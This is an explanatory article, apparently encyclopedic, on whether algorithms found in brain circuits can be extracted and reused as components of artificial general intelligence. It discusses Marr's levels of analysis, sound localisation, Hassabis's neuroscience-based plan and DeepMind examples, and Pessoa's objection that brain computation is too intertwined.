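# Whether algorithms found in brain circuits can be reused as components of artificial general intelligence

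## What it means to take an algorithm out of a brain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. The human brain can already do them, so one possible way to build AGI is to find out how the brain works, one function at a time, and write its methods into software. This plan relies on systems neuroscience, the study of how circuits of neurons and whole brain areas produce perception, memory and action. Supporters point to vision, learning from reward, and the grid cells that seem to help rats keep track of where they are. Critics reply that brain computation is too intertwined for one part to work alone.

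A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. When it fires, a short electrical pulse runs down a long fibre, the axon. At the synapses, where the axon meets other neurons, the pulse releases molecules that make those neurons more or less likely to fire. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. A circuit is a group of neurons whose connections let them do something together, such as detect movement in one direction. A brain area is a larger region, usually containing many circuits, that anatomists distinguish by its cells, its wiring or what its neurons respond to.

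Artificial neural networks resemble brain circuits only in outline. Such a network is a program made of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. Engineers choose the goal of training, but they do not write the method the network uses to reach it. That method ends up in billions of weights, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares working it out to the job psychologists have always had with the mind. The units are also much simpler than biological neurons. According to Quanta Magazine, it takes five to eight layers of them to match the complexity of a single biological neuron.

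### Marr's three levels

The usual account of what could be transferred from a brain to a machine, when their parts are so different, comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on human and machine vision at MIT in the 1970s. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. He proposed that its regular circuitry acts as a large, simple memory for motor skills. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) recalls that the theory disappointed him even if it was correct, because it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. It implied that a versatile arm would need a large memory, but not what to put in that memory or why. He found recordings from single cells just as unhelpful. Charles Gross and his colleagues had found neurons that respond to the sight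 of a hand, but nobody could use that finding to write a program that detects hands.

Marr decided that the missing piece was a description of the task itself, separate from any description of the cells. He ended up with three levels. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

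Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. At the computational level the register does addition, which Marr derives from what shoppers expect of a bill. They expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't matter, that paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and that returning an item cancels its price. Only addition satisfies all of these. At the algorithmic level the register needs a way of writing numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and a procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The implementation is wires and transistors, or gears in an older machine. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the register with a different implementation.

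Taking an algorithm out of a brain means describing a circuit at the algorithmic level well enough that a programmer could write down the same steps without reproducing its cells. This is possible, at least in principle, if a brain and a computer can share an algorithm as a child and a cash register can. Marr's complaint about the hand-detecting neurons also provides a test of success, since someone who really knew how they worked could program a hand detector.

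### One problem, two algorithms

Finding where a sound comes from shows the levels at work in an actual brain. Take two ears a distance d apart and a distant sound at an angle θ from straight ahead. The sound has to travel an extra d·sin θ to reach the farther ear, so with a speed of sound c it arrives there late by

delay = (d/c)·sin θ

With the ears d = 0.2 m apart and a speed of sound c = 343 m/s, the delay between the ears is zero for a sound straight ahead, about 0.29 milliseconds at 30° and about 0.58 milliseconds at 90°. On a real head the delays are somewhat longer because the sound has to bend round the skull. At the computational level, the task is to recover the delay from the two signals and then convert it into an angle.

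The formula also limits what any owl, human or robot can learn from the delay. A sound at 150°, behind the listener, produces the same delay as one at 30°, so a listener cannot tell front from back by the delay alone. The delay also gives direction less precisely toward the side, since one degree changes it by about 10 microseconds near straight ahead but by less than 2 at 80°. A neuron's pulse lasts around a millisecond, longer than the entire range of delays, so it is far from obvious how neurons could measure them.

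In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for finding the direction of a sound from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Signals from the ears run along fibres past a row of detector cells, and each detector fires most when both signals reach it at the same moment. Because signals take time to travel along a fibre, each position in the row delays one signal by a fixed amount relative to the other. If a sound reaches the left ear 0.29 milliseconds early, the signals coincide at the detector whose left-hand route is 0.29 milliseconds slower than its right-hand route. The position of the most active detector therefore indicates the sound's direction. Mathematically, a detector with delay δ multiplies the left signal, delayed by δ, by the right signal and adds up the products over time. The δ with the largest total gives the difference in arrival time.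 Engineers call this cross-correlation, and a few lines of code can run it on signals from two microphones.

Barn owls have a brainstem structure that closely fits Jeffress's scheme. Fibres from the two ears enter it from opposite sides, the length of their path through the tissue supplies the delay, and the neurons along the way respond best when inputs from both ears arrive at the same time.

Mammals appear to solve the same problem differently. In gerbils and guinea pigs, many neurons in the corresponding part of the brainstem respond best to delays longer than the animal's head can produce. That would be a strange arrangement if the position of the most active cell indicated the sound's direction, because many cells would never be the most active. A common reading of the recordings is that each side of the brain has one broadly tuned population of cells, and that the balance of activity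 between the two populations gives the direction. On this reading, the cells' responses change fastest for sounds near the midline, where a small change in angle changes the delay most. Researchers still disagree about the details and about how far the owl's scheme applies to any mammal.

Knowing what function a brain circuit computes does not tell you which algorithm it uses. In stereo vision, for example, the brain has to match points in the left eye's image to points in the right eye's. Marr and Tomaso Poggio published one algorithm for this problem in 1976 and another in 1979. Experiments on human viewers persuaded them that the brain does not use the first but roughly does use the second. Marr's chapter explains that two algorithms for the same problem tend to fail in very different ways when the input is poor, so people's errors are evidence about their method. If several algorithms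 would work, an engineer may not care which one the brain uses and can treat it as one candidate among them.

Marr described his levels of analysis as "coupled, but only loosely". That looseness lets an algorithm move from tissue to silicon, but the hardware still matters. Connections are easy to add in a brain, where fibres grow in three dimensions, and harder to add on a conventional chip, so a method that suits neurons because thousands of them work at once may suit a chip badly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a stronger view, held by some philosophers of science, the mechanists, that the levels are simplified descriptions of a single mechanism and not independent layers. If the mechanists are right, any algorithm taken from a brain is an approximation that omits some of the biology. The omission seems to do little harm for sound localisation, but that may not hold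 for memory or planning.

### What counts as a module

Taking a part out of a brain presupposes that the brain has parts, which are usually called "modules". People use that word for at least three things that need not occur together.

Taking an algorithm out of a brain can mean isolating a patch of tissue devoted to one job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, substantially revised in 2025) lists proposed examples such as area V4 for colour and the fusiform gyrus for faces. It can also mean isolating a function that damage can remove while leaving the others intact. Some people with brain injuries lose only the ability to recognise faces, and others lose only the perception of motion.

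Programmers use the word "module" in another sense, for a piece of a program that takes in and gives out only a few specified things and hides its inner workings. A programming guide from Argonne National Laboratory, an American research centre, treats this hiding of information as the purpose of a module, because it lets a programmer change one module without disturbing the others. The guide adds that grouping functions together because they deal with the same part of a problem does not usually make code easier to reuse.

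The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied a similar idea, which he called informational encapsulation, to the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The viewer's knowledge that the lines are equal is not available to the process that judges their lengths.

An algorithm only needs a narrow interface to be reused in AI. An engineer who copies it needs to know its inputs and outputs, but not where the cells are. Jeffress's scheme easily qualifies because it takes in two signals and outputs one delay, and it would still qualify if the owl's detectors were scattered across the whole brain.

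Neither the effects of an injury nor the wiring of tissue reliably shows which part of a brain carries out a function. Losing face recognition after an injury shows that the damaged region contained something face recognition depends on, but that region may not do the recognising. Cutting a lamp's power cable also puts out the light, though the cable doesn't produce it. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) tested artificial networks split into sub-networks, with more or fewer connections between them. As these connections became sparser, three separate measures of specialisation rose together. But networks with fairly strongly separated wiring could still have almost no division of labour, and specialisation was assured only when the links between sub-networks were very sparse. The test case was simple and hand-made, so the exact threshold means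 little for brains, but the result is a reason not to infer function from wiring alone.

Better evidence for a narrow interface comes from giving a process only its supposed input. In 1960 Bela Julesz made pairs of random-dot images that were identical except that a central square in one was shifted sideways. Each image alone looks like noise, but when each eye sees a different one, a square appears to float at a different depth from the rest. In his chapter, Marr takes this as proof that the brain can analyse stereo depth without help from recognised objects or outlines. It is good evidence that the brain can do this, but it doesn't show whether the process stays so isolated when other cues are available.

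Narrowness also comes in degrees. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are "weak but not negligible" (the wording is from *The Architecture of Complexity*, University of Colorado course notes on his essay). Much of the argument about brains is over how weak these interactions must be for a brain to count as nearly decomposable.

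### Two questions

Two other ways of using the brain don't require extracting separate algorithms from it. Whole brain emulation would copy a brain's wiring and dynamics into a computer without first understanding its algorithms, while neuromorphic hardware imitates the implementation level, with chips whose elements behave somewhat like neurons. Extracting an algorithm keeps the upper two of Marr's levels, the computational and the algorithmic, and leaves out the implementation. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) uses this distinction to set the authors' approach at the AI company DeepMind apart from both neuromorphic computing and the Blue Brain Project, an effort to simulate brain tissue in detail.

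This route to AGI depends on whether neuroscientists can find such algorithms for the functions that general intelligence needs, and on whether the algorithms work outside the brain they came from.

A brain circuit may have no algorithm simpler than the circuit itself, in which case even perfect recordings would not reveal one. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished Type 1 problems, which have a clean theory, from Type 2 problems, which a system solves through many simultaneous processes whose interaction is "its own simplest description". He thought the likeliest example of Type 2 was protein folding, where many forces act on a chain of amino acids and any of them may be decisive at some moment. He suspected that separating a figure from its background in vision might be another. He admitted that failing to find a clean theory does not show that none exists, so a researcher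 can never be sure that a problem is Type 2. He also noticed that the clean results so far tended to concern low-level functions. Sound localisation is one of these, so a clean algorithm for it is only weak evidence that reasoning or language has one. A Type 2 problem can still be solved without a simple theory, as trained networks have shown by predicting the structures of almost all known proteins with high accuracy.

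The answer to the second question may be no whatever the answer to the first, because a method can suit its old surroundings but not its new ones. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) illustrates this with the vision component of a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. The kind of network it used gives much the same response wherever in the picture an object appears, which helps a system that has to name the object but hurts one that has to locate it. The owl's circuit would have a smaller problem of this kind on a robot with microphones a metre apart. The delays there run up to 2.9 milliseconds, and a row of detectors with delays fitted to an owl's head would have no cell for most of them. The same steps would still work, but an engineer would have to recalculate the delays and convert the output, a position in a row of cells, into a form the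 rest of the robot could use.

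## The case for building AGI from brain algorithms

Demis Hassabis proposed building AGI from the brain's algorithms in August 2010, at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on the future of AI. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists his talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Hassabis, a former video game designer, began a PhD in cognitive neuroscience in 2005. By 2010 he was a research fellow at University College London, and he co-founded DeepMind that year.

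Two days before the talk, The Kurzweil Library published an interview with him, *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He wanted to know "what algorithms the brain is using to solve the problems we need to solve" to reach AGI, and was not interested in spiking neurons, synapses or brain chemicals. He and his colleagues would look for the algorithms with brain imaging and single-cell recordings, then implement them in an AGI system. The implementation might be completely different from the brain's because the system would run on silicon. He ruled out whole brain emulation because he thought it was at least 50 years away.

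His example of a missing algorithm was one that gets from perception to abstract knowledge. He thought there was no good algorithm for learning from images what a city is, or how heavy something is. People do this easily, so he expected neuroscientists to find a method in the brain that engineers could use. He wanted more algorithms like HMAX, a vision program that Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT modelled on the visual system.

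Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The human brain has general intelligence, so general intelligence is physically possible.
2. The brain achieves it by solving many smaller problems, such as recognising objects and recalling events, and it solves them with algorithms that neuroscientists can identify.
3. Researchers can describe those algorithms without describing the cells that carry them out.
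4. Engineers can rebuild the algorithms in silicon and combine them into one system with general intelligence.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, but by itself it doesn't favour this plan over whole brain emulation or an approach that ignores the brain. Premise 3 holds for at least one circuit, the one barn owls use to locate sounds.

The argument depends most on premise 2. A few circuits with known algorithms can't establish it, because the plan needs an algorithm for every function that AGI requires and engineers can't supply another way. By Hassabis's own account, forming abstract concepts was one of those functions in 2010, and he was still looking for how the brain does it. Supporters of the plan offer the least argument for premise 4. In the interview, Hassabis described a plan to put the algorithms into one system but did not argue that they would work together.

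### Inspiration and validation

For the centenary of Alan Turing's birth in 2012, *Nature* asked four researchers whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence. In his contribution to *Avoid the cerebral blind alley* (Brooks, Hassabis and colleagues, 2012), Hassabis complained that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain as a source of algorithms, although they now had tools for looking inside it that Turing lacked. He argued that structures in the brain, such as grid cells or the layers of cells that process vision, may inspire new algorithms. He also argued that findings about the brain may validate existing algorithms, by making it more plausible that a general AI system would include them.

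Hassabis repeated both claims five years later in a review with Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick. They begin from the idea that there are vastly many possible designs for an intelligent system and very few of them work. If so, it makes sense to start the search near the only design known to work. This is a stronger use of premise 1, but it depends on working designs being rare. If there are many, an engineer might find a different one sooner.

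An engineer can get a useful idea from a theory of the brain that later turns out to be wrong, because the idea only has to produce a program that works. Validating an algorithm with neuroscience requires more, because the algorithm's presence in the brain has to be evidence that general intelligence depends on it. Suppose that the brain is certain to use an algorithm if general intelligence depends on it, and has a 50% chance of using it otherwise. Finding that algorithm in the brain then only doubles the odds that general intelligence depends on it. If that chance were 5%, the odds would rise twentyfold.

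Some of the brain's algorithms may exist because neurons are slow. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who also wrote for *Nature*'s feature, pointed out that signals travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly in the brain than in a processor. The brain makes up for this by doing many things at once in successive layers, while a computer can rely on fast search and an enormous memory. Owls and gerbils also seem to find sounds by different methods, so an algorithm's presence in one animal doesn't show that the task requires it.

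Hassabis and colleagues also recommend using validation to decide where to spend effort. If an algorithm performs disappointingly in a machine but is central to the brain, they think engineers should work harder on it before giving up. Neural networks are the best example. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop them, told a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023) that the basic idea is implausible at first sight. Few people would expect a large network of simple units to do complicated things just by changing the strengths of its connections. He thinks researchers explored such networks only because of neuroscience.

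### What had crossed over by 2017

Hassabis and colleagues credit neuroscience or animal psychology for many methods already in use. These include temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions, and the layered networks that recognise images. Three of their other examples show in more detail what engineers took from the brain and what they had to add themselves.

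DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. Consecutive moments in a game are very alike, and a network that trains on them in order tends to forget what it learned earlier. DQN therefore stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Hassabis and colleagues trace this to a theory in which the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records an event after one exposure and then replays it so that the cortex can learn from it gradually. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017), a shorter account of the review, describes the evidence from rats. Cells that fire in sequence as a rat runs through a maze fire in the same sequence while it rests, and the rat does worse in the maze if experimenters interfere with this replay.

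The resemblance is loose, since DQN draws its memories at random while the rat's cells keep them in order. The history is also more complicated than the review suggests, because the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin was already using experience replay in learning programs in 1992, three years before the earliest paper the review cites for the two-system theory.

The differentiable neural computer, another DeepMind system, borrowed its structure from psychology. Psychologists had described human working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time, as a central controller with separate stores. Earlier networks with a memory did not separate control from storage. The new system had a neural network as its controller and a separate table of numbers that the network could read from and write to. It learned to find the shortest route through a map like that of a subway, which the earlier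 networks could not do. However, its designers had the controller learn how to read and write instead of copying a procedure from the brain. They used end-to-end training, in which a single error at the output adjusts all the parts together.

The third example concerns forgetting. When a mouse learns a task, some of its synapses grow, and the enlarged synapses persist for months even as it learns other tasks. If experimenters shrink them again, the mouse forgets the task. DeepMind's researchers turned this into elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that mattered most for an old task A while a network learns a new task B. Training then reduces not just the error on B but

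error on B + (λ/2)·Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is weight i's value after task A, Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly the penalty protects old knowledge. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 from its old value adds a penalty of 0.5 if Fᵢ is 100 but only 0.005 if Fᵢ is 1. Protecting important connections matches the findings in mice, but the measure of importance comes from statistics.

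In all three cases, engineers took the idea of what to build from neuroscience and worked out for themselves how to build it. Hassabis and colleagues admit that the past contributions "have rarely involved a simple transfer of full-fledged solutions". Their examples are good evidence that AI researchers can get useful hints from the brain, but much weaker evidence for the 2010 plan, which depended on neuroscientists having identified algorithms that engineers could rebuild.

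The abilities they expected next were an intuitive grasp of the physical world, learning from a few examples, transferring knowledge to unfamiliar situations, and planning by imagining possible futures. They concede that nobody knows the brain's method for the last two. They call human transfer of high-level knowledge unknown and relatively unexplored, and say it is uncertain how the hippocampus runs its model of the world forward. So premise 2 was least secure for the abilities that AI still lacked.

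### A catalogue of elementary computations

A more systematic version of the plan would list the brain's algorithms before trying to build anything from them. The psychologist Gary Marcus, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and the computer scientist Tom Dean proposed making such a list in *The atoms of neural computation* (*Science*, 2014). They doubted the old idea that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, repeats a single circuit everywhere. In a companion paper, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), they suggested that the cortex contains many different building blocks, each performing an elementary computation that the brain reuses. They compared the proposed list to a microprocessor's basic instructions.

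Their draft table matches each computation to a possible algorithm, a possible neural circuit and a likely place in the brain. One entry is gain control, which keeps a cell's response within a useful range. The proposed algorithm is divisive normalisation, in which a cell divides its own input by the total input to its group plus a constant. In a simple version,

response of cell i = xᵢ / (σ + Σⱼ xⱼ)

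With σ = 10, two cells with inputs of 10 and 30 respond with 0.2 and 0.6. If both inputs rise tenfold, the responses become about 0.24 and 0.73, so the second cell still responds three times as strongly as the first and neither reaches its maximum. The formula contains no biological terms, and a programmer can write it in one line, so gain control is the kind of component the argument needs.

How the brain handles variable binding is much less settled. Binding means attaching a value to a role, as when a listener works out that "dog" is the subject of a sentence. It matters for language and reasoning. Marcus and colleagues describe four rival accounts of how the brain might do it. In one, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, acts as a pointer that selects which other part to update. In another, the cells for a role and its value link the two by oscillating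 in step.

A third account represents each role and each word as a long list of numbers, spread over the activity of many neurons. A fixed operation, circular convolution, combines the list for "subject" with the list for "dog", and the same connections could combine "subject" with "cat". Each number in the result is a sum of products, c_k = Σⱼ aⱼ·b_(k−j), where the index wraps round at the end of the list. A reverse operation recovers a noisy copy of "dog". This works in software, but Marcus and colleagues say it is not yet clear that the brain has the precise connections it would require. An engineer could use any of the four schemes without waiting for neuroscientists to find out which one the brain uses, but then the algorithm would not have come from the brain.

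Marcus and colleagues cite physical differences between cortical areas to support the idea that the cortex is varied. Cells in the prefrontal cortex have, on average, up to 23 times as many dendritic spines, the small bumps that receive signals, as cells in the primary visual cortex. Neurons in frontal areas are also more likely to connect back to one another. These differences make it plausible that the areas compute different things, which is all Marcus and colleagues claim. The areas could still carry out the same algorithm with different parts, as in Marr's cash register example.

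The catalogue alone would not produce AGI, just as a programmer who knows a microprocessor's instructions still has to write the program. Marcus and colleagues name several systems as steps in the right direction, including DQN and Spaun (a simulated brain that combines vision, memory and movement), but conclude that "none of these go far enough". They also argued for looking beyond deep learning because it had made little progress in reasoning or understanding language. Language models have since made that argument much weaker, although their success doesn't show whether the cortex is uniform.

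### The plan after language models

Hassabis changed his mind about how much AI needs from the brain. At the CBMM panel in 2023 he described neuroscience's contribution as a "soup of ideas" and said that leading AI systems were increasingly diverging from how the brain works. He had come to realise this four or five years earlier, as language models kept improving with scale. Before then, he would have asked how a machine could form abstract concepts without grounding them in the physical world, which is close to the problem he set himself in 2010. "It just turns out, there is this other way to do it," he told the panel. He compared the internet to oil because it was a store of human knowledge that happened to be there for AI systems to use.

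Engineers gave language models a great deal of abstract knowledge without knowing how the brain acquires it, which weakens the argument that working designs are rare. The example is imperfect because language models are still neural networks and learn from text that people wrote. But it does mean that even a long-standing gap in AI is poor evidence that the solution has to come from neuroscience.

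Hassabis still saw room for ideas about planning and memory, though he said "perhaps the peak of that has passed now". He suggested a different job for neuroscientists, using their analytical methods to work out what is happening inside AI systems. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) introduces, Hassabis recalled studying neuroscience for "inspiration for algorithmic ideas" and said the effectiveness of transformers, the networks behind language models, was probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years.

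He still looks to the brain for clues to what AI is missing. In an interview published by CMSWire, he agreed that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as better memory or continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. According to a transcript on Versolexis, he told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that the brain handles continual learning "very elegantly", probably by replaying the day's memories during sleep. In 2017 he and his co-authors had proposed elastic weight consolidation for the same problem. The hint from the brain was useful but did not fully solve it.

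Other researchers still expect neuroscience to contribute a lot to AI, and many of them now work under the name NeuroAI. The term covers both the use of AI to model brains and the use of neuroscience to improve AI. *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, a column in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, suggests that studying animals could help AI learn from less data, use less energy and balance several goals at once.

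A human genome holds about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, and the brain has more than 16,000 connections for each bit. The genome can't list the connections one by one, so it must contain compact rules for building circuits that work with little experience. The columnist thinks similar compression could help artificial networks learn from less data. Hinton told the CBMM panel that humans' advantage in learning from little data is smaller than it looks. He said people used to compare a student who already knew a great deal with a network that knew nothing, and that a large language model facing a new task doesn't need many more examples than the student.

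The columnist writes that a live conversation with a chatbot takes at least 100 times as much power as the whole human brain uses. He or she attributes the brain's efficiency to its tolerance of unreliable synapses and to the rarity of its spikes, about one every ten seconds for a neuron in the cortex. Both belong to the implementation level, which Hassabis's plan deliberately left out. Copying them might greatly reduce the energy AI uses without giving it a new algorithm. On balancing goals, the columnist concedes that researchers have not yet clearly stated the computational problem, so they have not reached Marr's top level.

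The largest commitment to the plan in recent years comes from the Astera Institute, a research organisation founded in 2020. Its co-founder Jed McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced in February that George would lead its AGI research, with over $1 billion committed for the coming decade. George came from Google DeepMind and had earlier co-founded Vicarious, whose vision system could read the distorted text of CAPTCHAs after relatively few examples. Before that he worked at Numenta on a theory of the cortex. Marcus and colleagues, who also think AI should learn from the brain, cite his work among the single-circuit theories they doubt.

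McCaleb says current AI lacks four abilities: pursuing a coherent goal through a long and complex series of actions, learning continuously from experience, learning most tasks from a handful of examples, and coping reliably with situations unlike its training data. His claim about long tasks is already too strong, since AI agents can now work for hours on a single programming job. His strongest example is continual learning, which Hassabis also names. A sensible way to keep the list accurate, described on Astera's *Neuro-AI* page, is to measure progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI systems.

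Astera also funds the neuroscience meant to supply the algorithms. Astera (2025) put Doris Tsao, known for working out how neurons represent faces, in charge of a programme with more than $600 million over a decade. It is unclear whether the $1 billion includes this money. Tsao's team is pursuing the hypothesis that the brain builds its picture of the world from elementary units and rules for combining them, much as a speaker builds sentences from words and grammar. They plan to record from large numbers of neurons, propose the units and rules, and then write patterns of activity into the brain to see whether these produce the perceptions that the rules predict. If the experiment worked, it would support premise 2 for an ability much closer to thought than finding the source of a sound.

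## The objection that brain computation is too intertwined

Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, thinks nobody can write the catalogue of elementary computations that Marcus and colleagues proposed. His book *The Entangled Brain* (2022) describes the brain as a highly interconnected system that does not divide neatly into independent parts. He writes in *Emergence in the brain, Part II*, a Brains Blog post based on the book, that in many cases there is "no catalog of functional atoms" that together produce behaviour and mental states. If he is right, the plan to build AGI from brain algorithms fails at its second premise, because the brain does not reach general intelligence by solving many smaller problems separately.

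Pessoa writes about understanding brains, but others have drawn out the implications for building AI. According to *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012), brains have no natural division into structural or functional parts, and anyone who wants to create "brain-like intelligence" will eventually have to face that.

### One area, many jobs

Early in the twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex into about 50 areas per hemisphere by the look and arrangement of the cells in stained slices. He believed that each area had its own mental function. In *The entangled brain*, an essay in the magazine Aeon, Pessoa writes that this programme should by now have produced a list of pairs (A₁, F₁), (A₂, F₂) and so on, matching each area to its function. Nobody has produced the list. Studies may at first link an area A₁ to a single function F₁, but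 as they accumulate, they link it to F₁, F₂, …, F_k.

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson made this pattern the centre of a theory he calls neural reuse. Brain Inspired's *BI 152 Michael L. Anderson*, a podcast episode about his book *After Phrenology*, describes each brain area as active in several mental functions, working with different partners for each. Anderson's evolutionary explanation is that when a new ability such as language is useful, recruiting existing circuits takes fewer resources than growing new ones. He predicted from this that areas that are older in evolution should take part in more functions, because there has been more time to recruit them. He also predicted that recent abilities should draw on more widely scattered areas, because there were more useful circuits around the brain by the time those abilities appeared.

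However, the reuse of brain areas for many functions does little harm to the plan by itself. Email programs, banks and games all use sorting routines, and programmers value the routines more because they are so widely useful. In his earlier papers, Anderson separated an area's "working", the operation it performs, from its "uses", the mental functions it serves. If each area has one working and many uses, then areas are close to the reusable building blocks that Marcus and colleagues wanted to list. Engineers could then copy an operation that language and movement both rely on, though copying "the language area" would be a mistake. The objection holds only if an area's working changes with the other areas it works with. Anderson moved toward that view in *After Phrenology*, where he gives areas tendencies rather than fixed operations.

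### When the partners change the job

In *Emergence in the brain, Part I* (The Brains Blog, 2023), Pessoa describes how this could happen. He considers a mental process that relies on regions R₁ to Rₙ, which have their own functions f₁ to fₙ, while the whole circuit has a function F. In some systems, a researcher who knows every f can work out F, perhaps with effort. Pessoa calls F emergent when the individual functions do not give even a good approximation of it.

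Pessoa's example is fear extinction. An animal learns that a light precedes an electric shock, then learns to stop fearing the light once the shocks stop. Pessoa thinks it is too simple to say that the thalamus passes on the sight of the light, the hippocampus supplies information about the setting, the amygdala produces fear and the medial prefrontal cortex suppresses the amygdala. Many more regions take part, and the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex send signals in both directions, so neither comes first. He doubts that neuroscientists who studied each region by itself would ever have discovered extinction.

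He also describes a more extreme possibility, that the regions have no well-defined functions until they work together. His example is an experiment by Hart and Huk (2020) in which monkeys had to briefly remember where to move their eyes. Neurons in a frontal area and a parietal area kept firing through the delay, and their activity matched so closely from trial to trial that Hart and Huk proposed treating the two areas as a single functional unit. Pessoa concludes that this short-term memory cannot be divided between the areas.

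A lot of anatomical evidence supports this idea. According to Pessoa, about 60% of pairs of cortical areas in macaque monkeys are directly connected. The cortex also forms loops with deeper structures, and regions with no direct link can coordinate through a third region. Regions form temporary groups that change with the situation, so regions A, B and C might work together on one occasion and A, C and D on another. Chemical signals called neuromodulators can also change what whole circuits do. Quanta Magazine describes them as molecules that spread widely and let the brain adapt over seconds to minutes, and quotes a neuroscientist who says you would have no idea where to put such an effect in an artificial network.

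Natural selection would have done little to prevent this intertwining, because it acts on the whole animal. Pessoa points out that brains evolved to help animals survive and reproduce, not to solve isolated mental problems. A circuit that happened to benefit from a signal with another function would have kept using it.

If engineers copied one brain region, its connections would be tuned by experience to signals from other regions that the copy lacks. To supply those signals, the engineers would have to understand the other regions, which depend on still others. Knowing how half of the brain works would then provide less than half of the components for AGI, and possibly none.

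Pessoa admits that most neuroscientists don't share his view. *The pernicious danger of cortical brain maps* (2022) blames the resistance partly on maps like Brodmann's, which encourage researchers to think in terms of areas. Another reason is that the alternative is hard to put into practice. In *Unraveling the entangled brain*, a commentary on the book, Druckmann and Rust say that researchers still have to develop theoretical frameworks for separating cause and dependence in such a system.

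### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves reached a similar conclusion about AI in 2011 while responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity" by 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed our own. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware, and that researchers could get this software in three ways: by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the necessary understanding was unlikely to arrive by 2045.

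Their reason was what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because every closer look turns up more variation among neurons. They also argued that more data on structure would not be enough. In an article that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses, they compared the problem to simulating a bird in flight, which requires knowing how everything works together as well as having a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy.

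Allen and Greaves had claimed that evolution and experience refined each neural circuit individually. In a reply reposted in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil argued that the genome is too small for that, since he estimated that it compresses to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that the brain repeats a modest number of designs very many times with variations, and he offered the cerebellum as an example.

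The genome's size is a weaker limit on the complexity of an adult brain, which has also learned for decades. A short description also doesn't guarantee separate parts. The rule "connect every cell to every other cell" is very short, but a network built by it has no natural divisions. Kurzweil addressed the variety of circuits but not their intertwining.

The complexity brake is a separate argument from intertwining, because a brain made of perfectly separate parts could still take centuries to understand if each part were complicated enough. An intertwined system can also have a short algorithm. Pessoa compares the brain to a flock of starlings, whose swirling patterns belong to no single bird. But each bird follows only simple rules about its nearest neighbours, and programmers have simulated flocks convincingly with a handful of such rules since the 1980s.

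Small circuits give some support to the brake. The pyloric network, a group of neurons that drives rhythmic movements in a crustacean's stomach, is arguably the best-understood neural circuit in any animal. *Neurobiological reduction* recounts what happened when Greenberg and Manor modelled it in more detail than usual, with five types of neuron and almost 50 coupled equations. The model reproduced the rhythm and showed that it needs a particular potassium current together with synapses that weaken briefly after use. But the model was too complicated for them to see why, so they went back to a simpler one to find the mechanism. The lesson for the plan is mixed. The added detail made the circuit harder to understand, but they could explain it without all of that detail, and an algorithm is also a simplification that leaves out most of the cell.

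### Why Simon expected parts

Pessoa says that neuroscience mostly follows Herbert Simon in looking for nearly decomposable systems, which have strong links within each part and weak links between parts. Simon's example was heat in an office building where thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in one room reach the same temperature within hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out.

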